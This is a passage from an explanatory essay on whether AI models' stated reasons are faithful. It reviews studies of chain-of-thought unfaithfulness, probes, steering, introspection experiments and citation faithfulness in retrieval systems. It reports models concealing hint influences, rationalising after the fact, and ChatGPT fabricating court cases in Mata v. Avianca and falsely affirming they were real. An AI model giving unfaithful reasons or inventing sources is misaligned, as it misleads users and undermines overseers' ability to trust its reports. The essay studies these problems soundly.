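| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rate amounts to two pairs. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning usually didn't mention hints, because the two studies measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often a hidden leaning towards yes or no determines the answer to an ordinary question. Anthropic measured how often the model's reasoning mentions an influence on its answer when there is one. A model could rarely be biased, yet its reasoning could still usually omit the bias when it occurs.

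Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the models may not be rationalising, because the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls. In many pairs the models cited different facts, such as different release dates for the same film. If a model recalled the wrong date and reasoned from it, its stated reason would be mistaken but could still be its real reason. However, in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models cited the same facts both times but switched arguments, which differences in recall can't explain. In another 52% only the facts differed. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models selected those facts to fit the answer, but the evidence for this is weaker.

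The same team looked for bad reasoning behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. Its final answer, that only *n* = 1 works, was correct. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step clearly invalid.

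This text doesn't justify the answer even on the truth reading, since one failed attempt doesn't show that no solution exists. But a reader who knows some mathematics can see the gap without knowing anything about the network. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for finding answers to distrust than for certifying answers as correct.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning

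Researchers can also look for signs of an answer inside a model before it starts to reason. They train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts something from a network's internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five small models on four kinds of two-choice question. It used probes on the models' activity at the end of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:", to predict their eventual answers.

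The paper scores a probe by how often it ranks a random case in which the model later answers yes above a random one in which the model later answers no. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.988 and 1 on questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, but only between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles. Writing out the reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on the logic puzzles, so they seem to have worked out more of the answer while writing.

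An answer can be predictable before a model has settled on it, because the model may reliably reason its way to that answer. The researchers therefore tried *steering*, adding to the model's internal activity to push it towards one answer while it writes. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and then called the sentence plausible. In other cases the model wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so something else in the network must have produced the conclusion.

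The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected that answer directly instead of changing a decision the model had already made. The researchers also tried steering one reasoning model, with little success. Their results are good evidence that small models often have an answer before they write their reasons, but weaker evidence about models trained to reason at length.

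The same experiments show that a model can follow its written reasoning even when it doesn't need that reasoning to reach an answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the reasoning was replaced with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. We expect something similar of a person who bases a claim on a reason, so reasoning may not be idle just because the model would have given the same answer without it.

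Mirtaheri and Belkin studied three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint the model had been given. Before a model wrote anything, a probe could predict whether the hint would change its answer, with scores between 0.65 and 0.82, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

They also considered a harder problem for someone reading the reasoning, which is telling whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given it without the hint. Probes that used only the activity before the reasoning did about as well as another model, GPT-5-nano, that read the whole text. Probes that used the activity at the end of the reasoning did better. The network evidently contains information about the hint's effect that ordinary users, who have only the text, can't easily get from it.

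However, information inside a network may not affect its answer. In two of the three models, probes applied at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option with over 86% accuracy, even when the model had rejected that option. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the answers.

### What an omitted influence leaves open

Reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still be true and may still have influenced the answer. A hint could make a model reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, as Adede's remark about the dog prompted So-Hyun to remember the breed. The answer would then rest on the argument, even if the model would not have found it without the hint.

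*Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways in which a hint could work. It could lead the model to write reasoning so poor that the model would reject it if it hadn't seen the hint. Or it could introduce a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, each of them reasonable. Checking only whether the word "expert" appears doesn't distinguish these cases. The paper proposes rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning to see which sentences shift the final answer.

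Some omissions may also be a matter of chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had three models write 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely they were to acknowledge the hint at least once in a given number of tries. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance rose steadily with more tries, coming close to 90% with 16 tries for one small model but staying below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a tag in the formatting or a pattern of black squares, more tries made little difference. The paper takes the result for the professor's opinion to mean that many omissions come from incomplete rather than misleading accounts.

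This is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it helps the user less, because they normally see only one response. If that response leaves out the professor, the user doesn't learn of his influence, even if many other responses would have mentioned it.

A model's confidence also affects the results. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning tends not to change the answer when the model starts with a strong belief, but that unfaithful reasoning is more common when the belief is weak. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), a measure of unfaithfulness at the answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). The measure had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so confirming an answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was faithful.

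### Hard tasks and recent models

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes each token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a mathematical result which implies that such a network can't solve certain problems without written steps once the input is long enough. One example is working out whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. A model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but then its answer has to depend on what it wrote.

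So causal faithfulness should be highest where the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer. Even there, the text may not be explanatorily faithful, since a model could depend on a step without stating what led it to write that step. Many questions people ask chatbots also don't require written reasoning. According to Pan and colleagues, it improves accuracy mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often makes a negligible difference on questions of knowledge or common sense.

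*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a preprint, reports how much the answers of 16 more recent models depend on individual written steps. On two tests, one of classifying short texts as positive or negative and one of school mathematics, general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, needed fewer than 18% of their steps. On the mathematics test, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 54% and o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, needed 88%. Grok-4 needed only 1.4% of its steps on the sentiment test with its reasoning mode on, less than with it off.

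The preprint calls reasoning with such low figures "decorative", which goes too far if it implies that the reasons are false. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 86–96% of the questions correctly, and Lanham and colleagues' results suggest that a model that finds a task easy can lose a step and still answer correctly. The figures show that these models' written reasons often weren't needed for the answers, at least on easy tasks, but not whether the reasons described how the models reached them. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as their developers' most capable.

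The preprint attributes o4-mini's result to training that rewards models for reasoning their way to the right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that reasoning models took fewer illogical shortcuts than ordinary ones. But this training rewards neither correct intermediate steps nor openness about what influenced the answer, so they expect shortcuts to persist unless developers change their methods. Training models to state such influences can apparently help a lot. One such method they cite reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

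## Reasons requested after the answer: a report or new text

Reasons a user requests after the answer can at most describe what produced the answer, and some researchers argue that these reasons can't do even that.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the strongest case that the reasons are new text. Sarkar argues that a request for an explanation just runs the model again, whereas a real explanation would have to draw on what produced the answer, such as the model's weights or the network's activity at the time. If the model cannot access these when it writes the explanation, it is theoretically impossible for the explanation to reflect them.

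Sarkar adds that the same is true when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in one message. The request may change the answer, and even improve it, because the model takes the whole message as input, but the explanation still has no special connection to how the model got its answer. He thinks even "post-hoc rationalisation" is too generous, because it implies that the model reflects on what it did. He describes these explanations as "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications".

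One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. He treated the reply as a check on the earlier output, but it was more output from the same source.

Sarkar thinks such explanations can still be useful. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, not how the network came up with it. He suggests that a chatbot asked for an explanation should reply that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. On the truth reading, good arguments of this kind would meet the justificatory burden, even though the model disclaims any knowledge of why it gave the answer.

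Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, repeat the claim that models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. They too recommend treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate. But they say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is too strong for reasons the user can check, such as 59 × 61 = 3,599.

The view also has some experimental support. Lee (2026) tested six recent models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* and concluded that explanations given afterwards are better regarded as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as accounts of how the models reach their judgments.

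### What a later reply can draw on

Sarkar's argument depends on the model having no access to its earlier computation when it writes its explanation. For a typical language model, that isn't quite true. As the network processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, which make up its internal activity. A mechanism called *attention* lets the network use the internal activity for earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Attention only works backwards, so later tokens can't change the activity for earlier ones. If the same network processes the same opening of a conversation again, it will compute the same activity, apart from small rounding differences.

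When a user asks how the model knows that 3,599 isn't prime, the run that writes the reply has access to the internal activity from which the model produced "No". Either the software has stored that activity or the network computes it again. If the model had already found the factors 59 and 61 by then, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had found the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the line, the reply could use them. Writing an explanation is another execution of the model, as Sarkar says, but it can include the earlier one.

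A later reply can therefore draw on

- the words of the transcript, including the question and the answer;
- the network's internal activity for those words, through attention;
- the model's earlier chain of thought, if the product keeps it in the transcript.

The internal activity is harder to use than the words. Each layer can only read what the layers before it computed for earlier tokens. If the model works something out in its last few layers, only the last few layers can use it when the model later gives its reasons, which may be too late to put it into words. The answer can also depend partly on chance. If the model gives "No" a probability of 60% and "Yes" 40%, the software picks one at random with those probabilities, and nothing in the network explains why it picked "No".

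Some products remove a model's earlier reasoning from the transcript before the next turn. The model then processes its old answer without the reasoning that led to it, so its internal activity for the answer differs from when it wrote it. It has to explain the answer from the question, the answer itself and whatever it learned in training. The same happens if the user pastes the answer into a new conversation, or if the product switches to a different model before the user asks for reasons.

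A model that still has the full transcript could in principle base its explanation on what produced its answer, but nothing in its design makes it do so. When asked why 3,599 is composite, it can write a convincing explanation by working out the factors for the first time.

### Evidence that models ignore what is available

Anthropic's study of addition is the clearest example, because the researchers could compare Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 with evidence of what happened inside the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, then asked how it got the answer.

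The model computed the answer by the same steps as when the researchers gave it only the sum. One path estimated the total at around 92, and another found the last digit using a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model used the same fact in other contexts, such as predicting the year in a journal citation, where it had to add the volume number to another year. When the researchers replaced this fact with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

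The explanation was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no sign that it had carried a 1 or added the tens exactly. The model described the schoolbook method even though the activity that produced its answer was available when it wrote the explanation. This single example, from a small model that is no longer current, shows that a model can fail to use what is available to it, but not how often this happens.

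Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested on a larger scale whether models can report on their own computation. He used eight *open-weight* models, whose published weights let researchers alter the computation directly. He gave each model questions from standard benchmarks and altered one part of the network's internal activity. Then, either immediately or after the model had completed the task, he asked it whether anything in its computation had changed. He also asked the same questions in runs where he had altered nothing, so a model that always said "yes" would get no credit.

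The models couldn't tell the altered runs from the unaltered ones. Their score was about 0.5007, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe identified the altered runs from the internal activity with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes. A model that he had trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated less confidence in it when he had altered its activity, which gave a score of 0.647.

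This is strong evidence that a model can have access to information without using it, but it has two limits as evidence about reasons. The models had at most 15 billion parameters, and Ferrara leaves open whether larger or closed models would do better. Also, an artificial change to the network is an unusual thing to ask a model about, and a model that fails to notice one might still be able to report which considerations led it to call a number composite.

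Models' descriptions of themselves can also change with the wording of the conversation alone. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every submission and added a new requirement each time. Whenever a model used a tool, it had to rate its state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). By "state" Szeider means only what the models reported, and he makes no assumption about feelings.

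One of the tools supposedly reset the model's "processing state" and relieved strain, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. After models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool that reported the system was running normally had much less effect, and none on Claude Opus 4.5's ratings. The reset tool's soothing description produced the drop even when its message was neutral. Szeider also told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress, but this didn't remove the effect in two of the four.

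The ratings might still have been accurate, just as someone who takes a sugar pill believing it to be a painkiller may truthfully report less pain. Szeider accepts that the models might be faithfully reporting an internal state that words can alter, but says that either way the ratings don't indicate whether a model is making progress. His experiment concerns states rather than reasons, and the models gave their ratings as they worked rather than afterwards. It is relevant here because a request for reasons also comes with wording that suggests what a suitable reply would be.

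Lee's experiment is the closest of these to an ordinary request for reasons. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and said he was unsure whether he was happy, while the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the students' ages and genders. In 603 sessions she then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

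When the models saw the three texts without any context, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time (guessing would give 33%) and stated an average confidence of 88%. It assigned the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions. Yet its explanations were the most self-critical. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, while no other model did so in more than 18. It also began 108 of the 114 by thanking the user. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own errors doesn't track how well it judges.

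That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful. If DeepSeek V4 attributed the formal text to an adult because it associates formal writing with adults, then "I stereotyped the writer" is a true account of its mistake. If its explanations are accurate, a model that stereotypes often should also admit it often. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the texts correctly in the same version of the task, so it had fewer mistakes to admit.

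The explanations also don't show that the model consulted its earlier computation. It wrote them after learning the correct ages, and anyone who compared those ages with its guesses could have reached the same diagnosis. The 108 thank-yous suggest that it was following a formula for responding to corrections. Lee searched the explanations for words but didn't test whether the explanations matched the causes of the models' choices. She also calls the work a case study, since it used only three texts on one topic.

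### Disowning a word that someone else inserted

In the choice blindness experiments, people often gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had actually rejected. Researchers can run a similar test on a model, because its earlier replies are text in the transcript. They can insert a word into a reply and continue the conversation as though the model had written it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can tell what it meant to write. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. It could have concluded this from the transcript, where the word plainly didn't fit, so Lindsey also changed the model's internal activity for the text before the word. He added the pattern that represents the concept of bread. The visible transcript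 was the same, but now the model accepted the word as intentional.

This is evidence that a later reply can reflect earlier internal activity. The words in the two versions of the conversation were identical, so only the change in activity can explain why the model disowned the word in one and accepted it in the other. Lindsey infers that the model checks its earlier activity to determine whether it was responsible for what it wrote. He requires that the model's account would have been different if its internal state had been different, and that the model couldn't have inferred that state from its own visible output. His result meets this standard, which a merely plausible explanation would fail.

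Lindsey cautions that this ability is highly unreliable and that failures remain the norm. In a related experiment, he told models that he might inject a concept into their activity and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, noticed the concept about 20% of the time even when he injected it at the best layer and strength. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models detect such injections at moderate rates and never falsely claim to have detected one. They found that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

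Ferrara's models did no better than chance, but they were smaller, and in Lindsey's experiments the most capable models generally did best. The studies are compatible if the ability is weak, depends on how developers train a model and is missing from many models.

The experiment with "bread" also tests something narrower than giving a reason. A model can disown a word just by comparing it with what it was about to write, without any record of why it was about to write something else. Suppose someone changes a model's answer about 3,599 from "No" to "Yes". If the model had found the factors, it might notice that "Yes" doesn't match what it was going to say. If it was guessing and "Yes" was nearly as likely as "No", it would have little to notice.

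A model can also be wrong about its own intentions, as people can. After Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model, it said it had chosen a word that it hadn't. Its internal activity caused the mistake, whereas the people in the photograph experiments went along with what they saw.

A full equivalent of the photograph experiments would swap a model's answers for plausible alternatives, ask for its reasons, and count how often it defended the substitute. Some results suggest that many models would often defend it. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that, of the hints they tested, a fake earlier reply was the most effective at changing a model's answer, and GPT-4 defended its own wrong answers about primes with factors that it rejected elsewhere. But the models in the first case received the hint before answering, and GPT-4 had made the mistakes itself, so these results don't measure how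 often a model would notice a substitution.

### Using a model's explanations to predict its answers

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model received short descriptions of real or realistic cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave the company, and had to choose between two answers and explain its choice.

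Five other models then predicted how the first model would answer a second case, which differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Each predictor saw the first model's answer to the original case and made its prediction once without the explanation and once with it. An explanation that the patient's age was decisive, for example, should help a predictor when the age changes.

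Mayne and colleagues measured how far the explanation closed the gap between the predictors' accuracy without it and perfect accuracy:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation would have closed 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, explanations actually closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. So every model's explanations contained some true information about how it decides, but they left most of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected.

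The predictors could have learned this from any sensible discussion of the case, so Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was more capable. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Morris and colleagues found that people have a similar advantage over observers when they describe how they choose between homes to rent.

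Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was about 15% for the smallest models and about 7% for the most capable ones.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have been decisive, since the model abandoned it when following it would have killed the women. Gascón recommends the same kind of test for the reasons that Jim gives the hiring committee.

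When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sensitive features (sex, race and age) did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they weigh the most relevant features, rather than trying to hide bias.

But predictions can fail even when an explanation is accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and that trivial changes in wording can change its answers. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer for each case, so some apparently misleading explanations may reflect this instability. They also randomly varied whether a model gave its explanation before or after its answer, so their figures aren't only about reasons given afterwards.

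Their test measures whether an explanation describes a pattern in the model's answers, not whether it describes how the model reached any one of them. A model might learn from training that it tends to treat older patients as more likely to have heart disease, and mention age for that reason, without using any trace of how it reached this answer. Its explanation would still help the predictors.

### Training models to report on themselves

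If models have access to their earlier computation but often don't use it, training might teach them to. But it is hard to tell whether a trained model is reporting on itself or has just memorised the right thing to say. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two that relies on a side effect of the training: teaching a model to describe its behaviour also changes that behaviour slightly.

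Researchers recorded how a model with 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed, using these records as the correct replies. By the end of training, the model responded differently to some hints. On the questions where this happened, its descriptions matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though it had been trained only on descriptions of its old behaviour. A model that had only memorised its training would have described the old behaviour.

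The same thing happened on two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether the writer of a story was in the wrong, and it may be more lenient if the writer tells the story in the first person. In the other, it decided whether to refuse a request, and the user's supposed occupation may matter. The descriptions matched the new behaviour in 82% of the disputed cases for the stories and 63% for the requests.

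Guo and colleagues also copied the network's internal activity from one question into another at various points. They found that the changes that shifted the model's answer also shifted its description of itself in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the network uses much of the same activity to answer a question and to say how it would answer it.

The effect appeared only when training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its descriptions fitted the original model better than the current one. The correlation inside the network was also lower, at 0.53.

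These models learned to answer a narrow kind of question, in which the researchers name a possible influence and ask what difference it makes. When asked an ordinary "how do you know?", a model has to identify the influence itself. Guo and colleagues show that a model's account of itself can change with its behaviour even when nobody has described the change to it, but they don't claim that the models are aware of their own thinking or have complete access to their computation.

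Models can also become better at describing themselves without being trained to. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for invented characters. A character called Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines based on noise, price and three other features. The researchers gave each feature a random weight but never stated the weights in the training data, so a model could learn them only from examples of choices. They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each feature mattered to the character.

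A model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. At an early stage, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. After further training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well but never learned to report accurately how they chose. Their reports correlated negatively with their choices.

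The researchers then compared which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, the overlap was much greater in the models with accurate reports (similarity score 0.34, compared with 0.08). The reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the models with inaccurate reports.

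Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference accurately only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for the parts that put it into words to use. This fits the restriction on what attention can read, since a later reply can make little use of what the network computes in its last layers. The evidence comes from a single artificial task, but the method is attractive because it can distinguish accurate from inaccurate reports without anyone checking what the reports say.

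### The shared-source reply

The models in this experiment reported their preferences accurately, even though they gave the reports in separate conversations and so could not look back at their choices. They could do this because the training that gave them their preferences also eventually made them able to describe those preferences.

This suggests a *shared-source reply* to the fresh-text view. A model's answer and its later reasons come from the same weights, so the model may give the reason it relies on in cases like this one, even if it doesn't draw on the computation behind this answer. Suppose a driver slows down at a blind corner and her passenger asks why. She may not remember making any decision, but if she says she slows down when she can't see what is coming, she is probably right about why she did it.

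Sarkar's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns access to the process behind a particular output, and the driver's answer doesn't depend on such access. Her answer can be right because the habit that made her slow down also shapes what she says about it. The finding that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do fits this view better than the idea that explanations are just convincing text. A more capable model could presumably write convincing text just as well.

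However, a common source doesn't guarantee that the reasons fit the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same weights to add 36 and 59 and to explain how it did it, but it had learned to add and to explain addition separately. The smaller models that chose washing machines well and misdescribed their choices also used one set of weights for both. So the reply establishes that a reason *can* reflect what a model relies on, but whether it does in a particular domain depends on how well the way the model answers there matches the way it explains.

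The reply is also weaker when something unusual affected the answer. A hint in the prompt or the order of the options may lead a model to an answer it wouldn't normally give. If it is then asked for its reasons, it may cite the considerations it normally relies on, which would describe its habits accurately but misstate why it gave this answer. The driver's explanation would be wrong in the same way if she actually slowed down because her phone rang.

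A user can apply Zerilli's test to look for a mismatch by checking whether the stated reason predicts the model's other answers. If a model says that 3,599 isn't prime because it is 59 × 61, it should call 3,593 prime, since 3,593 has no factors other than 1 and itself.

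## Citing a source as the justification

When a user asks a model how it knows something, the model may name a source instead of giving an argument. People often do this too, and the philosophical account of why citing a source can justify their claims also explains when it doesn't.

### Passing a challenge back to the source

In *Asserting* (2019, first published in 1983), Brandom connects the right to defer to a speaker with the permission that the speaker's assertion gives other people to repeat it. A student who hears from a mathematician that 3,599 is composite can defer to him about that claim and its immediate consequences, such as that some whole number between 1 and 60 divides 3,599.

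The student is entitled to defer to the mathematician only as long as he can back up what he said. If he admits under questioning that he was guessing, she has to justify the claim herself or withdraw it. Brandom distinguishes justifying a claim by a person's authority from justifying it by other claims that imply it. The student relies on the mathematician's authority when she names him, but not when she multiplies 59 by 61.

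Philosophers who study testimony, or what we learn from other people's word, also call deferral *epistemic buck-passing*. According to Baker and Clark, Sanford Goldberg uses this idea to argue that even *reductionists* can accept that testimony gives us a unique kind of knowledge. Reductionists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, hold that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves ultimately rest on testimony. Buck-passing might make testimony special because we can ask a speaker to defend a claim, but we can't ask this of other evidence, such as footprints in the snow.

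For a speaker to discharge her burden by deferring to a source,

- the source must exist;
- it must support the claim;
- it must be reliable on the subject;
- the speaker must have relied on it when she made the claim.

The last condition is based on Brandom's view that a speaker who defers has used her right to rely on someone else's authority. If she made the claim for another reason, she did not use that right.

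### Answers from training and answers from a search

A model that answers from its training alone usually can't identify a source, because many texts may have affected the weights that produced the answer and the network keeps no record of which ones did. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, points out that people cite by consulting their sources, which on a computer means searching a database. In a chatbot, only differences in the weights separate the words of a particular book from the rest of the training data, and other parts of the conversation can override those differences. Even when a model names the right book, it may just have predicted a reference that fits.

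People also forget where they learned things. Someone who says "I read it somewhere" probably did have a source, but the hearer can't go to that source to challenge the claim. Goldberg (2013) argues that when everyone knows a claim was made anonymously, speakers and hearers are generally entitled to expect less of each other. A claim that a model attributes to its training data is similar to an anonymous one, because nobody can say who is answerable for it.

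McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that only the people a speaker addresses, not those who overhear her, may pass challenges back to her. Most philosophers reject this condition. If he is right, a model couldn't pass challenges back to the author of a private letter in its training data, even if it could identify her. Published articles are less of a problem because they address anyone who reads them, including a user who follows a link. That user can pass challenges back to the author whether or not the model can.

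Many chatbots now search for documents and add their text to the model's input before it answers, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The model can then link its claims to particular pages. This meets Magnus's demand that whoever cites a source should consult it, at least in the sense that the model has the text. But a linked page may not support the claim, and it may not have influenced the answer.

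### Sources that do not exist

The best-known case of invented sources is *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York lawsuit that Sarkar uses as an example. The judge, Castel (2023), describes the case in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit that an international treaty sets for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

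Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy filing stops the clock. It asserted that it does, but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up". So the cases were after-the-fact reasons for ChatGPT's claim.

One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reports that when Schwartz asked to see the court's opinion, ChatGPT's reply began "Certainly!" The opinion it gave starts with a claim over one passenger's death, then turns to another passenger who couldn't board his flight from Bangkok, and cites other cases that don't exist. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

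When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and cited legal databases that, as Magnus notes, it had no way of consulting. In his first sworn statement, Schwartz suggested that this answer had reassured him before he submitted the cases. In his second, he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions. Castel took the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, but he told the court he never imagined that ChatGPT could make up a case.

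Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the invented cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, which attributed the decisions to courts that had never made them. Under American court rules, a lawyer can't pass on responsibility this way, since anyone who signs a filing must first make a reasonable inquiry into its claims. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. They had never asked to withdraw the filing, and he said things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases.

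### Real sources that do not support the claim

Avianca's lawyers reported within two weeks that they couldn't find most of the cases. It takes more work to discover that a real source doesn't support a claim, because someone has to read it. The filing also cited real decisions, but Castel found that only one of them supported the point Schwartz had cited it for, and another partly did. The invented *Varghese* opinion cited real cases too, one of which is about sanctions for misconduct by lawyers and doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule.

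Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement. They imagine a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife. The page exists and mentions Berlin, so a careless reader might accept the citation, but the page gives no reason to believe the claim.

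Citations can also be in the wrong place. In another of their examples, a user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers three months, with citations for the word "novel" and for the title, which the user already knew, but none for the three months. The citations therefore don't help her if she asks how the model knows the length of the coma. Wallat and colleagues warn that such trivial citations can also distort evaluations that average over all the citations in an answer.

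A correct citation doesn't guarantee a true answer either, because the document may be wrong. Like Bodo with his claim about the Sun, a model that relies on a mistaken encyclopaedia has an excuse but hasn't shown that its claim is true.

### Sources added to an answer the model already had

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to support it. Wallat and colleagues say the resulting citations are unfaithful by design, because documents the model hadn't seen can't have influenced its answer. Even if the system searches first, the model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause it.

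The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to base its answers on documents. For each of 1,444 real questions that people had asked, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages and collected its answer with citations. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor Penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, without any sentence that could make it evidence. They asked the question again with the altered document among the passages, and checked whether the model now cited that document for the phrase.

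The model repeated the original statement in 63–70% of cases. How often it then cited the altered document depended on which kind of document the researchers had chosen:

| Document to which the phrase was added | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document on the topic that the model had not cited before | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

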